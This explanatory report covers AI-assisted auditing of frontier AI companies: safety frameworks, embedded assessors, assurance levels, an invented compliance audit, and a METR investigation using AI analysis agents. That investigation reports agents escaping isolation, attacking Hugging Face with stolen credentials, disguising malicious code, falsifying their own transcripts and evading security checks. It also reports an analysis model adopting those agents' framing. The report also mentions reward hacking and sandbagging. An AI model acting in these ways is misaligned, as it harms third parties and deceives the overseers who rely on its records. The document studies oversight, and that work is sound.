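# Using AI systems to oversee the organizations that build AI

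## What does it mean to use AI to oversee an AI company?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems. They also largely decide which dangers to test for and when a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders who want to check those decisions have to work through company records such as test results, internal messages, minutes and incident logs. Using AI to oversee an AI company means giving part of that work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can search files, run analyses and write up findings with little human direction. An *AI auditor* is an agent, or a team of them, that examines a company's records and reports whether its conduct or claims meet a stated standard. The company being examined is the *auditee*.

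AI systems do little oversight of AI companies yet. Human auditing of these companies is only a few years old, and AI agents would work alongside the auditors or take over parts of their work.

### Auditing a model and auditing a company

Most outside checks on AI have focused on models. An evaluator gives a model a series of tasks and records how it behaves, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. An audit of an organization instead checks whether the company did what it said it would do and whether evidence supports its public statements. Model tests can provide some of the evidence for such an audit. For example, if a company has written that its model refuses a certain kind of request, a test can show whether that statement was true.

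Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave reasons for the wider view in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the procedures around the model, such as how staff respond when it does something alarming. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began well before any final version existed, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

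Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organization by one component examined in isolation. ("Frontier" systems, in their usage, are those no more than a year behind the best.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has also moved toward assessing whole companies. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company. It ran a pilot within months. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models.

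An audit of a company can examine three things:

- Particular decisions. Did the executive who approved a release have the results of the danger tests at the time?
- Governance processes. When an employee reports a safety incident, does the report reach the committee that the company's rules name?
- Safety claims. A company writes that its training did not reward a model for evading oversight. Do the training records bear that out?

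Investigating a company's decisions and processes requires different methods from testing its models. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) compares governance audits to case studies and journalism because the auditor has to establish "who knew what, where, and when".

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Within an audit, they distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim such as how much computing power a training run used, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organization.

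An investigation starts from an event, such as an accident or a complaint, and is meant to establish what happened. Continuous monitoring uses mostly automated checks to raise an alert when something changes. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep audits of slow-moving matters like safety culture, reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated checks on things that change daily, like system settings. They argue that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should come with a list of the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

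The value of an audit also depends on who does it. A company's own staff do an internal audit, while outsiders do an external one. Diakopoulos argues that an internal audit's value depends on the power and independence of the unit doing it, and that if the product team does the checking, it is better called an "evaluation". Insiders can see nearly everything but have a stake in the result. Outsiders may have no such stake, but Brundage and colleagues note that they often lack enough access to assess the risk.

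### The documents an auditor would check

AI companies have produced three kinds of document that give an auditor something to check against.

A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given threshold. By February 2025, METR had listed such policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

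A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces four claims that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI, and these have the form of a safety case. They are that training did not encourage "subversion", meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is important because a clean record in tests and daily use would be much weaker evidence if a model could hide such reasoning.

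A *risk report* is a company's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models and practices. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report covers, for each type of risk, what the models can do, how they behave, what protections exist and how much risk remains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor can therefore accept a report's main conclusion and still doubt whether the company has interpreted its own rules correctly. Reviews can also lead to changes in the report. After examining the equivalent section of the February report, METR (2026) issued an updated review that anticipated revisions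 to the public text.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Her objection is strongest against the broadest claims, such as "the risk is low". It is much easier to establish whether a committee met before a release.

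### Human assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company under an agreement on access and publication. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how such evaluators could follow the decisions behind a model, speak to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

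Anthropic, which had also pledged under a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication. Amodei had said beforehand that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

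Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but have to take METR's weighing of the evidence on trust.

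OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
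| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment, of the systems that watch its models, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Its protocols also include disclosure periods, which let it request a delay before publication. OpenAI has no general veto, but some terms work as partial vetoes. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists further restrictions. Transluce, a nonprofit research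 lab, controls the text of its report but may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access. The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The assessors have, however, won some freedom to describe their own limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)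 presents the right to explain the conditions of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. The scopes are a more serious limitation for oversight of the company itself, because nearly everything in the table concerns models and their safeguards, and very little concerns who made which decisions at the company.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verifying it.

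At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and checks more claims directly. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

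The employee-like access given to six METR staff looks like a step towards AAL-2. Transluce's six weeks of work with selected tests seems closer to AAL-1. Reaching higher levels would require auditors to read far more, because an auditor who suspects deception cannot work from documents the company has selected.

### Why use AI agents, and why people object

The main argument for using AI agents is the amount of reading involved. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with material that includes a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Human readers can only sample a collection that large, but a team of agents could read all of it.

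Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. Teams of six are far too small to meet that standard.

AI could also make oversight faster. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on November 5, about sixteen weeks after that date. By then METR had published a summary of its tests on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that checks can keep running as systems change. They also suggest that AI could summarize or analyze material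 too sensitive for a company to give outsiders directly.

Chiodo says that a million documents help an auditor no more than none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". AI agents weaken the first objection because they can read a million documents. They do less to replace access to people, because an agent confined to records can find only what someone wrote down. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what an auditor is missing.

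A further objection is that someone has to take responsibility for an audit's findings. Diakopoulos argues that audits do not produce accountability by themselves, only information that courts, regulators or the public must then use. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors include disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and in auditing, and loss of accreditation for bad work. These all depend on people and firms having something to lose, and an AI agent has no licence to revoke. Judgement is also a difficulty. Much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it, a problem that faster reading would not have solved.

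These objections tell against letting an agent reach and sign the verdict. They are much weaker against letting it do the reading.

### Three ways to use an AI agent

The choice of set-up depends on who instructs the agent and who receives its findings.

An agent can serve as a human auditor's tool. The auditor decides what to look for, the agent searches and sorts, and the auditor checks the results and signs the report. This arrangement would suit an inquiry like the one METR made into how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face incident. Responsibility stays with named people at an outside organization.

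A company can also run its own AI reviewer, as Anthropic has done by having its model Claude review its risk reports. Such a reviewer can see more than an outsider and can work before publication, when errors are easy to fix. But the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to do with its criticism, so the review, like any internal audit, is not independent of the company.

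A standing AI auditor would have its own mandate and continuing access to a company's records. It would choose what to examine within agreed limits and report to someone other than the company's management, perhaps a board committee or a regulator. No AI company is known to have given an AI system this role. The closest current proposal is the continuous automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues describe. It would cover system settings and the behaviour of public interfaces, which is a much narrower scope than a company's decisions.

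## What could an AI auditor check in a company's decisions and governance?

When a company releases a model, or lets its own staff start using one, it creates records such as test results, approval tickets, emails, minutes and access logs. An AI auditor with access to those records could compare what the company did with what its safety framework required. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. Compliance is easier than adequacy for an AI agent to review, because much of the evidence is in writing.

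### Auditing a decision step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company's safety framework says that before staff use a new model internally, the company must finish its danger evaluations, the head of safety must sign off in writing, and the board must be notified. Staff have begun using a new model, and an AI auditor has to find out whether the company followed the rule.

The auditor first turns the rule into conditions that records can show to be true or false. In this case, the evaluations, the written sign-off and the notice to the board must each come before the first internal use. Even a rule this simple needs some interpretation. It may be unclear whether running the model to evaluate it counts as internal use, or whether the evaluations are finished when the last test ends or when someone has written up the results. The auditor can list these ambiguities and propose answers, but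 a person should settle them before the auditor looks at any dates, because the choice may decide whether the company broke the rule.

Auditors in finance and technology often do this work with a control framework, which breaks each objective into specific practices, called controls, that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. A reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective. An AI agent could probably test all of them, at least where the evidence is in documents. Grading a company's commitments as written would take less work, but vague commitments would leave the grades open to interpretation.

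Next, the auditor lists the records that would show that each condition was met. Ideally, each event has at least two records from different people or systems, so that the auditor can check one against the other.

| Event | Where the auditor looks | What it finds (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finish | Test logs, results report | The last test ended on day 2 and the report followed that evening |
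| Staff first use the model | Access logs | An engineer outside the testing team used it on day 3 |
| Head of safety signs off | Approval ticket, emails | Written approval on day 5 |
| Board receives notice | Board correspondence, minutes | No record |

The auditor then puts the events on one timeline. This takes some care because a single record can carry several dates. A form may give day 2 as the date of approval, while the approval system shows that someone created the form on day 5. The auditor must also confirm that all the records concern the same version of the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cryptographic check that the version a company evaluated is the one it deployed. Without that check, the company could test one version on day 2 and give its staff another on day 3.

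The auditor can then check the timeline for contradictions and gaps. Use on day 3, before approval on day 5, contradicts the rule. The missing notice is a gap, which is weaker evidence because the agent may not have had access to the right mailbox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar tests for real companies, such as searching unredacted board minutes for any deployment that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors examine how a company uses its computing hardware. A company that cannot account for all of its hardware may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

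The auditor should ask the people involved about the discrepancy before reporting it. The engineer might have been helping with the evaluations, or the framework might allow exceptions. An agent can query the logs to see what the engineer did with the model, and it can draft questions for staff. It is less clear that an agent should conduct the interviews. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or have pay that depends on the company's success. They also note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. It is an open question whether staff would confide in an AI system in the same way.

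Finally, the auditor writes a finding. The sample finding that Gomez and colleagues provide has a risk rating, the problem, its impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix. In the invented case, the auditor's part might read:

> **Rating:** Medium
> **Finding:** An engineer used the model for ordinary coding from day 3. The head of safety approved it in writing on day 5, but the framework required approval before use.
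> **Evidence:** Access log, approval ticket, interview with the engineer
> **Impact:** Staff used a model without formal approval for two days.
> **Unresolved:** The board's correspondence and minutes up to day 10 contain no record that it was notified.
> **Recommendation:** Block access to new models until the approval system records a signature.

Listing the places searched lets a reader judge how much the missing notice means.

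### What the finding leaves open

If the logs are genuine and complete, the agent has established that the company did things in the wrong order, but not that anyone was in danger. The model may have been harmless, in which case two days of early use did no damage. Or the head of safety may have been wrong to approve the model at all, and signing on day 2 would not have made the decision better. The agent can check whether the head of safety opened the evaluation report before signing, but opening it is only weak evidence of careful thought.

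The records also leave out what people said aloud. The head of safety may have told the team on day 2 that the model was fine and filled in the form later. That would still break a rule requiring written approval, but it would be much less worrying than ignoring the head of safety altogether. The agent also can't tell from the timeline whether the rule was a good one. For example, a sign-off before internal use would come too late if the model could already do harm during training.

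A company could also formally follow every rule without taking any of them seriously. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that pausing a model is extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safety measures are adequate. They may treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Schuett would have auditors attend meetings and conduct interviews as well as review documents. This seems right, because the ticket recording an approval may not show whether the review was careful or hurried.

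Companies don't always follow their written policies, so auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. Gomez and colleagues note that the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. An AI agent might have found the problem by comparing the list of known weaknesses with the patching records, but would have missed it by reading only the policies.

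### Scope, records and frequency

Many large companies already have a team that does this kind of work. Internal audit, as Schuett defines it, evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board. Part-time directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on individual auditors' ability. Few people have expertise in both auditing and AI, but Schuett suggests that AI tools could strengthen auditors' abilities.

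Schuett saw no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit. The scores were based on written commitments, so a company could have an audit team that its framework does not mention.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of internal audit into models, the technical systems around them, and governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, and their findings stay valid longest because lines of authority change slowly, while findings about models go out of date fastest. The three depend on each other, since a well-run committee can approve a release based on a bad test. An AI agent's clearest contribution would be wider coverage, because it could run the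 same check of dates and approvals on every model version for which the company kept records. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can clear a company's flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.

Such an audit could use four types of information. The types and confidentiality ratings below come from Homewood and colleagues, and the last column lists work that an agent could plausibly do.

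| Type | Examples | Confidentiality | Work for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes | Public to medium | Map who may approve what |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, tickets | Low to medium | Trace each approval and find missing steps |
| Operational | Staff messages, interviews, meetings | Low to high | Search messages for warnings that nobody answered |
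| Technical | Test results, system logs, model weights | Mostly high | Build timelines and check claims against logs |

An auditor who sees only structural records learns how the company intends to govern itself but very little about whether it does. Operational records are much more revealing, but people may change their behaviour if they know someone is reading them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Companies also have a legal reason to be careful about what they record, since records showing that they knew of a possible harm and did not respond could help establish negligence. An agent that reads every message could worsen this problem more than a human team that samples a few hundred would.

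Annual audits are standard in many industries, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. A fixed schedule also gives staff time to tidy up before each audit. Homewood and colleagues see an advantage in reviews triggered by a release or an incident, because staff who take extra care for the reviewer will then do so when the risk is highest. But problems can build up unnoticed between triggers.

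Unscheduled reviews take six to eight weeks and suit unexpected events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a deployment without the required safety sign-off. Continuous auditing by software would be faster still, and in the invented case it could have raised an alert on day 3. It could also spare staff repeated requests for documents. However, it needs expensive infrastructure, secure handling of a great deal of sensitive data, and someone to oversee the audit software.

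### Automated compliance

A company could use similar agents to follow the rules in the first place. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will cheaply do a growing share of compliance work, including running safety tests, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and turning legal requirements into internal procedures. Businesses already sell early versions of such tools. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists commercial agents for researching regulations, managing regulatory changes and verifying compliance.

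O'Keefe and Frazier say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. They argue that cheap compliance would reduce the disagreement, since one side worries mainly about the cost of regulating too early. They propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it.

Their example, in which all the figures are placeholders, is a law against exporting certain models without authorization. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of computing power in training and could raise a non-expert's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halve the cost of engineering one. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models it covers. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, cost at most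 $10,000 per evaluation and produce a summary that people could review.

Suppose 200 models pass the cost threshold and five of them are dangerous. A tool that only just met the standard would wrongly flag about two of the 195 harmless models. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of catching all five dangerous ones (0.99 to the fifth power). The false alarms look manageable, but a one-in-twenty chance of missing at least one model that helps people make pathogens may be too high.

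O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several problems. Dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late. Regulators may struggle to measure how much money a tool would save. Some duties cannot be automated, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before distributing a model's weights. A malicious developer could also use the tool's verdicts to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

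They also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance tools. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume that they had complied unless evidence showed otherwise. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection. Enforcing that rule would require someone to check whether the company had left anything out, so companies that automated compliance would still need to be audited.

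A more serious objection is that automated checking favours rules that are easy to check. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend that advocates prefer policies that are more likely to be automatable. But a rule that the board must seriously consider the risk may matter more than a rule that approval must come before use, even though it is harder to automate. Brundage and colleagues already warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most relevant to risk.

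An automatability trigger could write that bias into law. To show that a tool has a 1% error rate, its developers need test cases with known answers. They can get these for dates and signatures, but it is much harder for help with pathogens. There may be no agreed answers about the quality of a board's judgement, so a rule about judgement might never take effect. The easy checks can still be automated, especially if human auditors spend the time they save on harder questions, but there is good reason not to make automation a condition for having a rule.

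### Risks missing from the company's list

An audit against a company's own framework can only find breaches of rules the company wrote. If a framework covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, perfect compliance is no evidence that the company has controlled any other danger.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

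Many of the commitments that do appear are hard to break. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. If a company promises only that it may consider pausing, an agent cannot find a breach, because nothing the company does would break the promise. The law could make this worse, because a company that faces fines for breaking its own rules has a reason to write fewer and vaguer ones. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

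Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with commitments that state what will trigger an action, and suggest that reviewers list every commitment that is too vague to test. An agent could draft that list in an afternoon, and it might be one of the most useful parts of the report.

Auditors can also look for omissions directly. Schuett proposes that they examine how a company decides which evaluations to run, and find out through industry bodies what other developers test for. An agent could compare all the published frameworks and list what each one lacks. This would help a lot, since Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But that score is still well short of the standard, and a comparison cannot reveal a danger that every company has overlooked.

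An auditor could also work backwards from a harm. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, the harm is a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditor maps the ways someone could misuse a model to carry it out, then identifies where the company should be able to stop them. An agent could also search incident reports and staff messages for problems that no rule covers. It would need permission to follow a concern wherever it led, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, an assurance level that is not yet feasible. With a narrower mandate, the agent could confirm every item on the company's checklist and still miss a problem that an engineer had described in messages it never opened.

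Even a broad mandate helps an AI auditor only if someone has noticed the problem and written it down. Otherwise, the company needs people whose job is to imagine how its models might fail, and new experiments on those models.

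## How reliable are AI agents at examining a company's records?

When an AI auditor searches a company's records, its *miss rate* is the share of real problems it overlooks, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. A report of no problems is nearly worthless if the miss rate is high, and a high false-alarm rate can give human auditors more flagged items than they can review.

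Researchers have measured both rates on records that people had already labelled. In a real investigation at OpenAI, AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators wrote down what went wrong.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the benchmark was scored.

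The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, who was under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth.

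The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded similar behaviour in training since May and the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how it handled the incident or how it planned to prevent another. The investigators were therefore studying the agents much more than the company, but they worked from the company's records and did the kind of reading that an audit of the company would need.

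By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a little shorter than a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading eight hours each working day would need more than thirty years to finish them.

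The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that was also under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks interfered with the analysis at first, so the company supplied a version without them. It also raised the limit on how fast the agents could read from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

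Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps through the transcripts. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces and looked for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

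The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that its staff had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps, including the final one on how agents evaded security checks. Still, the investigators judged that without AI, a similar inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were basic. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, which was free to look for anything interesting, found some good examples but also made many claims that did not hold up when people checked them.

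An early sweep for deception also missed that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. The investigators noticed this by other means, then ran a dedicated search and found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, about 7% of the total. Even that search missed several cases they already knew of. The alterations they found were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a record is true just because a computer system produced it.

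Other work by the agents proved largely accurate. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the agents helped build a method for estimating them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test the method, the investigators hid known times and tried to predict them, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were close to those too.

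People could test the timestamps against known answers, but they had no such answers for which anecdotes mattered or how deceptive an agent had been. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same divide in agents' work more generally. Agents finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but they are significantly weaker on problems that require strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. In a company audit, working out whether an approval came before a model's first use is close to the timestamp problem, while deciding whether the approval was careful is much more like judging the anecdotes.

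A subtler fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent did not make clear in its write-up that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

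METR did not think either analysis agent had lied, but this kind of error would matter a lot in a company audit. Employees who take a shortcut every week will write about it as if it were normal, and an agent that reads thousands of their messages may start to describe it the same way. This can happen to human auditors too, but it usually takes longer.

The investigators could not exclude deliberate deception either. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading transcripts full of that cooperation might have made it more likely to do so again. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed one. The worry has some basis, since METR found that agents given hard tasks elsewhere routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. A model from another company would have had less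 obvious reason to protect the agents in the transcripts, though models from different companies can miss the same things.

Better instructions reduced some of these problems. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But a human review would have taken thirty years, so the realistic alternative was for three people to read a tiny sample and guess about the rest. An AI agent that reads quickly but makes errors is a large improvement on that, provided the people using it know roughly how error-prone it is.

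### Who chose the records

The investigators worked hard to check whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI had picked the early set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

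So the set was missing most of the relevant activity, and the first search had also missed half of what it could have found. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then used a simpler, broader search to assemble about 1,200 transcripts. This time the agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

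The same test would work on ordinary company records. For example, an auditor could pick approvals at random from the ticket system and check whether the email archive contains the correspondence that should go with them. If much of it is missing, the archive is incomplete or the search is poor. The auditor needs to know which before concluding anything from what the agents did not find.

OpenAI also had considerable control over what the public could read. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The public version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

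Some readers objected to calling an investigation independent when the company sets its scope, edits its text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR's earlier pilot with four companies had drawn a similar complaint. METR had let companies withdraw without public notice, and had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. One reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

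METR concedes part of this. It says it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims, and credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

The investigation supports that last point, because OpenAI could have stopped at 285 transcripts but kept going, and the published findings were unflattering. The criticism is stronger for the questions nobody was allowed to ask, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, and more accurate agents would not have helped with those.

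### Testing AI auditors on labelled records

The OpenAI investigation shows what kinds of errors agents make, but not how often they make them, because nobody knows the right answers for all 1,300 transcripts. Researchers need records that people have already checked to measure how often agents make errors.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is one such collection, with 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems. Some of the agents misbehaved, mainly by *reward hacking* (getting a good score by cheating) or *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than they could). METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand and found 1,014 of them harmless.

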